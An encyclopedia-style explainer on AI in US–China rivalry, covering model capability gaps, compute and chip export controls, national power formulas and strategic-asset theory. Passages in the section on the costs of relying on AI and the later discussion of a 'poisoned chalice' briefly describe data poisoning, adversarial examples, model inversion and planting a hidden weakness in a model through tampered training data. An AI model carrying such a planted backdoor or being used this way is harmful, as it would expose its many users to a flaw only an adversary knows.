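# Artificial intelligence as national power in the rivalry between the United States and China

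## The two rivals and the technology they compete over

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of machines to do tasks that otherwise require a human mind, such as translating a letter, writing a computer program or finding a flaw in one. "Intelligence" here does not mean the information that governments' secret services collect.

The United States and China lead in building AI systems. In *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a study for its clients, JPMorganChase judged that the United States holds a real but fragile overall lead. It also judged that the US government is betting on having the most capable systems, while the Chinese government puts more weight on diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, and accepts cheaper systems that are good enough for a factory or a ministry.

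### Models and the words for them

The two countries compete over AI models, which are programs that learn from examples. Engineers feed a model huge amounts of text, images and code, and a training procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the outputs improve. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date. The American ones come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. The main Chinese contenders are Moonshot AI (whose models are called Kimi), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). The date matters because newer models can quickly overtake a leading one, as happened to Moonshot's Kimi K3. It ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

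A company can keep a model closed, which means it keeps the weights private, sells access over the internet and can refuse customers. It can also publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run this open-weight model, and no one can withdraw it. Most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed, as Brookings noted in *China is running multiple AI races*. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Airbnb, an American company, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

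Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars hoping to build it. Brookings found that Chinese developers talk about it less, though DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is an exception. Superintelligence would be AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

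Since September 2026, "superintelligence" has had another meaning in Washington. President Donald Trump wants official documents to call AI "super intelligence", as Walker reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (2026), and he has signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". The order gives SI the same scope that "artificial intelligence" already has in US law, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, including an online shop's recommendation engine.

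An American official who speaks of leading in SI may only mean leading in AI. The phrase is not evidence that the government expects machines that surpass human ability or is trying to build them. Tom's Hardware, in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, also raised concerns about confusion. The meaning may change again, since the order calls for the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition.

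### What goes into a frontier model

Developers need chips, electricity, data and researchers. The two countries differ most in compute, the capacity to train and run models, which depends on chips and electricity.

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that AI developers want most, and Taiwan leads the world in manufacturing advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the most advanced machines for printing the chips' circuits. AI chips also need a special kind of very fast memory, and China cannot make enough of it. American and Dutch export controls keep ASML's best machines out of China, and American rules bar sales of the memory to China, as 80,000 Hours explained in *China's AI runs on American chips*. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could put Chinese-made memory into only about 16 per cent of its AI chips in 2026.

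80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, puts American production of AI computing power at about fifty times China's. Its article argues that the United States has room to slow down, so its choice of figures deserves some caution, and the estimate must count as American the chips that American firms design but others manufacture. Still, the American lead is not in serious doubt. JPMorganChase, which is not arguing for a slowdown, also calls hardware the clearest American advantage, and its analysts expect no Chinese competitor to threaten ASML for at least a decade.

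China has access to much more AI compute than it produces. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027. Chinese firms buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but they mostly rent time on chips in foreign data centres. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data, because sending it to their rented servers over the internet could have taken months. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, puts the top American developers' AI compute at roughly sixteen times that of the top Chinese ones, even counting rented capacity. Washington has since tightened the rules on renting, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it lacks chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's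 AI ambitions are under threat* (November 2026).

China is closer to the United States in data-centre capacity and ahead of it in electricity. JPMorganChase puts installed data-centre capacity at 53.7 gigawatts in the United States and 31.9 in China, a ratio of 1.7 to one. These totals cover data centres of every kind, and many of the Chinese ones lack advanced chips; the bank repeats an estimate from early 2025 that as many as 80 per cent may be idle. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in 2023 China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States and almost a third of the world's total. If China could make or buy enough chips, it would have little trouble powering them, whereas American developers worry about having enough electricity to run theirs.

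Developers used to train models mostly on text and code from the internet. Increasingly, they also use practice tasks and the outputs of other models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model millions of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation.

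According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's best AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, and a growing number stay there to work.

Most of these inputs can be bought, and the Americans have far more money. By early 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced a combined $650 billion of AI spending for the year, according to Brookings, and they have since raised their plans. Brookings also cites a projection that total American spending on AI computing infrastructure will pass $2.8 trillion by 2029. Chinese spending is harder to add up, partly because about 80 per cent of the competition for state support takes place at the local level, according to CSIS. The market values of Chinese companies give some idea of what they can afford. In January 2026 Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, less than Tesla alone. China's six leading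 AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

### How far Chinese models trail

Published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI in late 2026 include figures of 3 per cent and nine months. They are hard to compare, partly because some are percentages and others are lengths of time.

The longest record of the gap comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of that index was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2 came out two weeks later at 144.6. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, also found a four-month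 gap in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The gap between open and closed models only roughly approximates the gap between China and the United States, because American companies publish some open models too.

Converting scores into a lag in months takes some judgement. Scores jump when new models come out, so a Chinese model rarely matches an earlier American one exactly. An analyst can count from the American model just above it or just below it, or fit smooth curves to both countries' results. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit curves. The lag also depends on the choice of dates. ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind by public release date, then adds about two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for a while, whereas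 Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

ChinaTalk also considers how far behind China would be without American models to learn from. The Institute for Progress calculates that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, cuts that lead by about half. ChinaTalk admits that the evidence for the second figure is thin. If it is roughly right, the observed gap understates how far behind China would be on its own.

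In April 2026 Stanford University's annual AI Index put the best Chinese model 2.7 per cent behind the best American one, Caixin Global (2026) reported. In October Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3 per cent on LiveBench, a set of tests for language models, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best entry scored 83.4.

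The same DeepSeek model does far worse on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis rebuilt at the end of October. Private questions or hidden answers now carry 60 per cent of the weight, so that developers cannot train on them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. Both results can be correct, because the strongest models' scores bunch together near the top when a test is too easy for them, and a two-point gap may be much larger on harder work.

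By late November the top scores on that index were 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tom's Hardware concluded that the gap might be growing to nine months, partly because Epoch AI had found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier. But that finding, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only the skills needed to attack and defend computers, and the lag may be different for other skills.

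Even within cyber, the results depend on the task. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint examination of the model in July 2026 by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. One of their tests measures whether a model can build a working attack from a known software weakness. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). But in November an Israeli security firm planted flaws in web applications it had built, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of them, more than any of the five American models in the trial. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* listed several caveats, including that the results depended on the firm's particular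 setup. The trial also included no Anthropic model.

A gap of six to nine months in general ability seems the fairest estimate for late 2026, since most of the shorter estimates date from earlier in the year. These estimates don't measure use, and surveys of adoption contradict one another, as CSIS points out. Microsoft found that 26.3 per cent of working-age Americans and 15.4 per cent of working-age Chinese were using AI in late 2025, while an earlier survey of organisations put China ahead. China clearly leads in factory robots, with more than five times as many at work as the United States in 2024.

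### Rivalry in the language of international relations

Scholars of international relations call this kind of competition a hegemonic rivalry, in which a leading state and a challenger compete to set the terms for other states. Those terms might be trade rules, technical standards or security arrangements.

Governments in that position tend to care about relative gains, or how much they gain compared with their rival. Suppose AI made the American economy 5 per cent larger and the Chinese economy 10 per cent larger. Both countries would be richer, but a US government that thought in relative gains would count the outcome as a loss.

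A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state feel less safe, and the second state responds with similar steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model from the spring of 2026, shows how AI can create one. It is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, which helps defenders fix them and attackers exploit them. Chinese officials cannot tell from outside which use the United States intends, so they have reason to want a similar model. Once they have one, American officials face the same uncertainty about China.

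This raises three questions. Why should a machine that solves problems count as national power? Does China want it for security, wealth, primacy over the United States, or some mixture of these? Could either government give up the capability while the other might keep it?

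## What national power is and how AI enters it

National power can mean a state's resources, such as money, soldiers, factories and engineers, or its ability to get its way with other states. States with more resources often get their way, but not always. Britain had far more resources than its American colonies but lost the war of independence. Similarly, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States today has extraordinary resources of every kind but has struggled to achieve many of its foreign policy aims.

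Most attempts to measure power count resources, because success is much harder to count. Correlates of War, an academic project that compiles data on states and their conflicts, takes this approach. Its *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) defines power as a nation's ability to exercise and resist influence, but explains that the project measures the material capabilities that contribute to power. The project did not aim to build the best predictor of who wins a war or a negotiation.

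Some critics doubt that measuring national power is worth much. The American Interest's *What Is Power* (2009) argued that scholars in this tradition exaggerated Soviet power for more than forty years and then failed to foresee the Soviet collapse. *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that no universal measure works, because power depends on the contest. An army good at fighting other armies may be bad at fighting insurgents. In 1938 Japan had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its output, yet it built a navy that could challenge the American one.

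This is a good reason not to trust rankings of states by power. The formulas behind the rankings are still useful for seeing where AI would count toward national power, because each one reflects its inventor's view of which resources matter.

### Four formulas

The Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, is the most widely used. It is the average of a state's shares of six world totals:

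CINC = (population + urban population + iron and steel production + energy consumption + military spending + military personnel) ÷ 6

Each term is a share, so a state with a fifth of every total scores 0.20. The current series, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, runs from 1816 to 2022. The researchers wanted indicators with roughly the same meaning throughout that period, which helps explain why the index includes steel but not computers. They also left out political institutions, reasoning that these affect how well a state uses its resources but are not resources themselves.

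Because the score has only six terms, an error in one of them can change it a lot. An earlier version of the data contained a typing error in the number of Russian military personnel for 2000, which alone raised Russia's score from 0.05 to 0.11.

Ray Cline, who directed World Power Studies at Georgetown, wanted to include the things that the CINC omits. His formula for perceived power is:

Pp = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

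C is critical mass, meaning population and territory, E is economic capability, and M is military capability. S is national strategy and W is national will. Because Cline multiplied the two brackets, a rich and well-armed state with no strategy and no will has no power under the formula. That is reasonable if power means success, but nobody can count will. An analyst has to judge it, and that judgement then multiplies everything the analyst could count.

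The political scientist Michael Beckley, in *The Power of Nations*, objects to totals such as population and gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year). A large population produces a lot, but it also needs food, schools, pensions and policing. Beckley therefore wants to subtract a country's liabilities from its assets and compare what is left. Since liabilities are hard to add up, analysts use a simple stand-in for the result:

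Power = GDP × GDP per head

The Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026) calls this the Beckley formula and gives it a weight of 0.83 per cent in a much larger index. Evan Hillebrand suggested that the builders of International Futures, a forecasting model at the University of Denver, use the same product to measure economic and technological capability.

Beckley's measure multiplies GDP by GDP per head, which greatly lowers China's score relative to that of the United States. China has about four times as many people, so if the two countries had the same GDP, China's GDP per head would be about a quarter of the American figure, and so would its Beckley score.

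Chinese analysts have their own concept, comprehensive national power (*zonghe guoli*). They began to develop it in the 1980s, when Deng Xiaoping was turning the country's attention from preparing for a major war to economic growth. Two early versions came from Huang Shuofeng, at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, and Wang Songfen, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Hu Angang and Men Honghua of Tsinghua University later built another. So there is no single Chinese formula, but the simpler versions are weighted sums:

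CNP = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

Each R is a score for one group of resources, and each w is the weight that the analysts give it. The groups vary from team to team but typically include natural resources, the economy, science and technology, the armed forces, social development, the government's ability to steer the country, and its influence abroad. Science and technology are thus scored separately, which they are not in the CINC or in Beckley's formula. Because the formula combines so many groups, the ranking depends heavily on the weights that the analysts choose.

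### One AI boom, four results

Suppose that AI raises output per head by 10 per cent in one state, whose population stays the same, while nothing changes in the rest of the world. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that this state starts with a fifth of every world total. The formulas then give these results:

| Measure | Further assumption | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
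| CINC | Data centres add 3% to the state's energy use | 0.2000 | 0.2008 | +0.4% |
| Cline | C = 50, E = 100, M = 100, S + W = 1; E grows with output | 250 | 260 | +4% |
| Beckley | None | 100 | 121 | +21% |
| Comprehensive national power | A weighted sum of world shares, with output as a fifth of the weight | 20.0 | 20.3 | +1.6% |

Beckley's score multiplies GDP by output per head. Since GDP is population times output per head, the score equals population times output per head squared. A 10 per cent rise in output per head therefore raises the score by 21 per cent (1.1 squared is 1.21) if population is unchanged. A 10 per cent rise in population, with output per head unchanged, raises it by only 10 per cent.

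The CINC barely changes because AI directly affects only one of its six components, energy use. AI has not added any people, city-dwellers or soldiers, and it need not add any steel. Data centres raise the state's share of world energy use from 20 to about 20.5 per cent, and the formula then divides that half-point by six. The government could also spend some of its new wealth on defence, but a 10 per cent rise in military spending would bring the total increase in the score to only 1.7 per cent.

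Energy use is an odd measure of AI, because if engineers ran the same models on half the electricity, the country would be better off but its CINC would fall. The published series also ends in 2022, so it misses nearly all of the recent boom in data centres.

In Cline's formula, a small change in the analyst's opinion could more than cancel the gain from the AI boom. If the analyst decided that national will had weakened a little, and lowered S + W from 1.0 to 0.9, the score would drop from 260 to 234. The Chinese result also depends on judgment. It would be higher if the analysts raised the state's score for science and technology as well, and they would have to decide by how much.

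These percentages do not measure how much more influence the state would have. A Beckley score that is 21 per cent higher does not mean 21 per cent more success in negotiations. The assumed gain in output from AI is the same in every calculation, so the gap between 21 and 0.4 per cent comes from which resources the formulas' inventors chose to count, before anyone was considering AI. An analyst can therefore make AI look decisive or trivial by choosing the formula.

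The example also assumes that AI helps only one state. If AI raised output per head by 10 per cent in both the United States and China, both Beckley scores would rise by 21 per cent and the ratio between them would not change, so a government that thinks in relative gains would see no benefit.

GDP also doesn't show who owns the AI. Suppose a Chinese factory raises its output by using an American company's closed model over the internet. The extra output raises China's GDP and its score, just as it would if the model were Chinese. But the American company could cut off the factory's access at any time. GDP doesn't measure that risk, which is a large part of what worries both governments.

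### Multiplier, labour or something else

The example treats AI as a multiplier that makes a state's existing resources more productive. Daniels and Chang think many analysts see AI this way, as a technology that makes aircraft, businesses and whole nations perhaps "10 percent faster and stronger". If that is all AI does, the existing formulas need only better data. States that are already strong would then gain the most, and competition would depend mainly on who adopts AI first and most widely.

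A bolder claim is that AI is itself a new resource, because it is labour that can be copied. A country that is short of engineers must wait about twenty years to raise and educate more, or persuade foreign engineers to move there. A company with a trained model can start another copy as soon as it has a chip to run it on. If a copy could do an engineer's whole job, the size of the workforce would be limited by chips and electricity rather than births.

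The numbers could become much larger than 10 per cent. If a country with 100 million workers had AI systems that did the work of another 50 million, and its factories, offices and power supply grew to match, output would rise by half with no change in the human population. Its Beckley score would more than double (1.5 squared is 2.25). Daniels and Chang suggest that defence planners may one day count autonomous systems and the domestic supply of AI chips the way they used to count soldiers and potential recruits. This could matter to both the United States and China, which have ageing populations and low birth rates.

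AI removes the limit set by a country's supply of engineers only if it can do an engineer's whole job. A system that does nine-tenths of the work still needs an engineer for the remaining tenth, so the supply of engineers still sets the limit, even if each one gets far more done. Daniels and Chang, writing in 2021, expected machines to take over rote mental work first, such as sorting through aerial images or working out what maintenance a vehicle needs. They thought the wider transition would take decades. They also expected productive scientists and engineers to become more valuable, because AI would let each of them achieve more. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts the shapes of proteins and spares biologists slow and difficult laboratory work, but it is most useful to a country that has biologists.

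The two claims favour different countries. If skilled people remain the bottleneck, China has a great advantage in its large and growing pool of AI researchers. If chips are the bottleneck, the United States has the advantage because it has far more compute. The bottleneck may well differ between occupations, for example between software and shipbuilding.

Daniels and Chang's main argument is that a major technology changes what states need and want, so what governments compete over may also change.

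New technologies change which resources a state needs. Railways made steel more important, the internal combustion engine did the same for oil, and nuclear weapons did so for uranium. For AI, Daniels and Chang list compute, data, skilled people, and organisations that have adapted to the technology. An army that has not adapted may own thousands of sensors and still be unable to use AI on their data, because each system stores it in a different format and nobody has cleaned or labelled it. Institutions also resist change. Many European armies failed to copy Napoleon's mass armies, even after he had beaten them repeatedly, because mass armies threatened the existing military hierarchy.

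Daniels and Chang use the Industrial Revolution to show how states' wants can change. Before it, productivity grew so slowly that conquering land was one of the main ways for a state to become richer and safer. Afterwards, a state could also do so by building factories and trading. Governments still wanted wealth and security, but conquest became a less attractive way to get them.

AI might change governments' aims in two ways that worry Daniels and Chang. First, it could make political control cheaper. In East Germany more than 1.5 per cent of the population worked for the secret police or informed for it. Software that reads messages and recognises faces can do much of that work, and watching one more citizen costs very little. Rulers who once feared having to choose between a modern economy and firm control of society may decide they can have both. Second, AI could make it cheaper to influence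 people in other countries. Daniels and Chang imagine a Chinese government concluding that heavy investment in AI propaganda is its best way to absorb Taiwan.

The evidence that AI changes what states need is much stronger than the evidence that it changes what they want. Compute has become as important as Daniels and Chang expected, and Washington now restricts China's access to it. Their emphasis on data is less convincing now. They thought that China's vast surveillance records might help produce better AI, which would then generate more data. That may hold for face recognition, but it is hard to see how footage of pedestrians would help train a model that writes software. As for what states want, Daniels and Chang themselves call the more advanced forms of information warfare speculative, and a government can use AI for surveillance or propaganda without changing its goals.

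### The costs of relying on AI

A state that uses more AI also gives its enemies more to attack. Daniels and Chang describe three methods of attack specific to AI. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from so that it learns the wrong lesson. An adversarial example is an image or sound designed to make a trained model malfunction. Model inversion lets an attacker work backwards from a model to its training data, which might include private or secret information. Attackers can also use ordinary hacking.

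Accidents are a separate problem. Engineers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output, which makes it hard to know when it will fail. Michael Jordan, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Daniels and Chang quote, compares the field to bridge-building before civil engineering was rigorous, when bridges sometimes fell. Automated systems may also react to one another faster than people can step in. In 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted false news, and American trading algorithms responded to it.

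Any account of national power should subtract these weaknesses, but the formulas above have no term for them. Beckley's principle of subtracting liabilities would cover them, but the proxy for it, GDP times GDP per head, rises with every productive use of AI, including uses that make a power grid easier to sabotage.

Daniels and Chang expect governments and companies to adopt AI despite the risks. They compare it to the information technology of the 1990s, which was so useful that people adopted it even though it had serious security flaws. Their forecast leaves open whether adopting AI would be wise.

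### What makes an asset strategic

Governments often call a technology a strategic asset, by which they mean that it is too important to their rivalry with other states to leave to the market. They can apply the label to anything they like. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, ask when a government would be right to apply it, and they answer with another formula:

Strategic level = Importance × Externality × Nationalization

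Importance is the asset's usefulness to the economy or the armed forces. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the people making the decision. For example, a company that invents a better production process pays for all the research, but other companies copy the idea and get some of the benefit. Companies therefore do less of this research than would be best for the country, which gives the government a reason to step in. Nationalization here means the degree to which the externality helps or harms one nation and not its rivals, rather than a government takeover of companies.

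Because the three factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any one of them is not strategic. A new brewing technique may be hard for competitors to copy, but beer is not important to the balance of power. Infantry need machine guns, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so the guns don't need attention from the top of government. Published basic research is important and benefits people far beyond the laboratory, but it also benefits people in the rival country. Ding and Dafoe think even nuclear weapons may score low, because governments already take full account of their effects, leaving no neglected externality to correct.

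Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality that can make an asset strategic:

- **Cumulative:** early leaders keep their lead because newcomers face huge costs or need long experience. Private investors may find such an industry too slow and risky to enter without help.
- **Infrastructure:** the asset improves many other industries or military units, and whoever pays for it collects only part of the gain. Railways in the nineteenth century are an example.
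- **Dependency:** the country needs a steady supply that has few substitutes and that an adversary could cut off. In the First World War the British blockade kept Chilean nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives, from reaching German factories.

Oil passes easily, since all three kinds apply to it. A few large companies dominate the industry, oil improves transport and weapons of every sort, and armies cannot operate without it. Before the Second World War, Japan bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States, and the American embargo of 1941 had devastating effects on its forces. The three kinds can also conflict. When Winston Churchill considered moving the British navy from coal to oil, he had to weigh faster ships with a longer range against the need to import oil from far away, when Britain already had plenty of coal.

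Jet engines qualify as strategic assets mainly because the advantage in making them is cumulative. They are expensive to develop, and manufacturers need long practice to make good ones, so a country that is behind cannot catch up just by spending more. When Ding and Dafoe wrote, Chinese firms still trailed the leading producers despite years of government support.

Ding and Dafoe found that chips in general have shown all three characteristics. They did not test AI chips separately, but the case for those is stronger. Very few companies can afford to design or make AI chips, which are useful in almost every industry. Their supply is also easy to interrupt, as China has experienced. A company that sells them abroad considers its revenue but has little reason to consider the sale's effect on its country's security, which is an externality for the government to correct.

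How to correct it is less clear. Ding and Dafoe discuss export controls on chipmaking machines. When they wrote, American firms held about half of that market. Cutting China off would exploit its dependence, but American firms would lose sales that help keep them ahead, possibly to European or Japanese competitors.

A freely downloadable model is the hardest case. It may be very important and may benefit thousands of companies that paid nothing towards it, but a rival can download the same file on the day it comes out. By Ding and Dafoe's test, the model is much like a paper in basic science, valuable but hardly strategic, because almost none of the benefit stays in the country that produced it. Dependency does not apply in the usual way either, since no one can withdraw the model. Ding and Dafoe similarly argue that armed forces will struggle to keep a lead in any application that builds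 directly on open civilian research, such as image recognition for reconnaissance.

That conclusion applies only to the model file. A country also needs chips to run the model and engineers to fit it into its factories and ministries, and the download includes neither. The publisher can also withhold the next version, and then Airbnb's copy of Alibaba's Qwen, for example, would gradually fall behind.

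Ding and Dafoe also sketch a fourth kind of externality, the "poisoned chalice", in which an adversary tampers with something early in the supply chain. An adversary who altered a model's training data could plant a hidden weakness and exploit it later. Thousands of users might then share a flaw that only the adversary knew about. A free model could therefore be strategic for the countries that adopt it, even if it gives its country of origin no lasting lead.

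Ding and Dafoe consider the infrastructure argument the most important for AI as a whole because AI can improve so many industries, a point Ding has since developed into a theory of how technologies spread through economies. They think dependency gets too much attention, but they wrote before the United States imposed its main controls on AI chips, and dependency looks more serious now, at least from Beijing. The cumulative argument has become harder to assess. The enormous cost of the newest models should keep newcomers out, yet Chinese developers with much less compute remain within about six to nine months of the leaders.

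Whether AI is strategic therefore depends on which part of it is meant, and governments have made mistakes by not drawing such distinctions. In the 1980s American officials worried about Japan much as they now worry about China. In 1986 the US government treated the entire machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Many of those tools were standard products available from many places. The limits also held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, who were starting to reduce American dependence on Japan. Meanwhile the Pentagon overlooked rayon fibre until 1988, when a clothing company called Avtex announced that it was closing. Officials then learned that Avtex was the only producer of a fibre that American missiles and rockets required, and they arranged a deal to keep it open.

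## How the United States came to treat AI as a strategic asset

In 2016 the US government saw AI mainly as a question of research money, jobs and public safety. That October Barack Obama's White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and a companion plan for federal research. The reports discussed how to regulate self-driving cars, how to keep automated decisions fair and which kinds of research the private sector would neglect. China came up mostly as a competitor in science. A chart in the research plan showed Chinese scientists overtaking Americans in the number of papers on deep learning, the technique behind today's models. The White House experts advised the government to monitor other countries' progress but did not suggest slowing it.

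Attitudes in Washington changed after 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The following year Congress set up a National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In its final report, in 2021, the commission warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the armed forces and commercial developers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. The request for export controls mattered most, because it offered officials a way to slow China's progress as well as speed up their own country's. Many of the commissioners came from the technology industry, which stood to gain from the higher spending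 and closer military ties.

Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, turned the idea into a doctrine in a September 2022 speech. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now needed as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department announced the export controls that are still the core of American policy.

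In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. It instructed government departments and intelligence agencies to help American developers get chips and electricity, to attract skilled foreigners, and to treat rival states' spying on the AI industry as a top intelligence priority. A companion framework banned some uses of AI, such as taking people out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The government also began to protect private AI developers, somewhat as it guards weapons factories.

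A month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. The recommendation was only advice, but it went beyond the earlier documents by naming AGI as the goal and proposing that the government acquire it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the proposal as a sign of how far the idea of a race had taken hold.

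Donald Trump's administration kept describing AI as a race but redefined winning as getting the world to use American technology. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Most of its measures aim to help build and sell AI: fewer regulations, quicker approval for data centres, more government purchases of AI, and exports of American systems to friendly countries. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning would mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". A stack is the set of chips, software and models that an AI service needs. The National Security Strategy of November 2025, the president's statement of the country's overall interests, also made it a goal for American AI technology and standards to lead the world.

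### How the chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, decides which chips to control partly by a score called total processing performance, or TPP. In simplified form:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

A chip can do more operations per second when each one uses shorter numbers. To put chips on a common scale, total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of those numbers in bits. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

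The October 2022 rule required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS included the second test because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow links between them waste computing time. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the H100's processing power but slower links, and was therefore legal to sell in China. DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts.

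The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed test a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and added lower limits for some weaker chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose score was just below the 2,400 limit that would have applied to it.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
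| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence needed | No licence needed |

The H20 does arithmetic slowly but has more and faster memory than the H100, which makes it good at running a trained model. TPP does not measure memory. In April 2025 the government required a licence to export the H20 to China anyway, and Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars' worth of inventory.

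Export controls need more than a list of chips, because companies can get chips in many ways or do without them. Suppose a Chinese company wants to use 1,000 H100s. If it orders them from Nvidia, Nvidia has to apply for a licence, which until 2026 BIS would refuse by default. If the company orders through a subsidiary in another country, the 2023 rule still applies, because it depends on where the parent company is headquartered.

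A Chinese company might try to buy controlled chips from a supplier outside the United States. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, so American law would not normally cover a sale from Taiwan to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers such sales through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American licensing to goods that foreigners make with American technology. The rule still applies to a controlled chip after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server. The company could also ask a foreign factory to make chips that it has designed itself. Factories have to presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and in November 2026 BIS made that presumption harder to overcome for designers from China and many other countries.

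China has difficulty making the chips itself because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also controls exports of the tools needed to make them. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) sets out the details. The 2022 rules also stopped American engineers from helping China's most advanced chip factories. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) brought more foreign-made tools under American licensing, and the same package restricted the fast memory that AI chips need.

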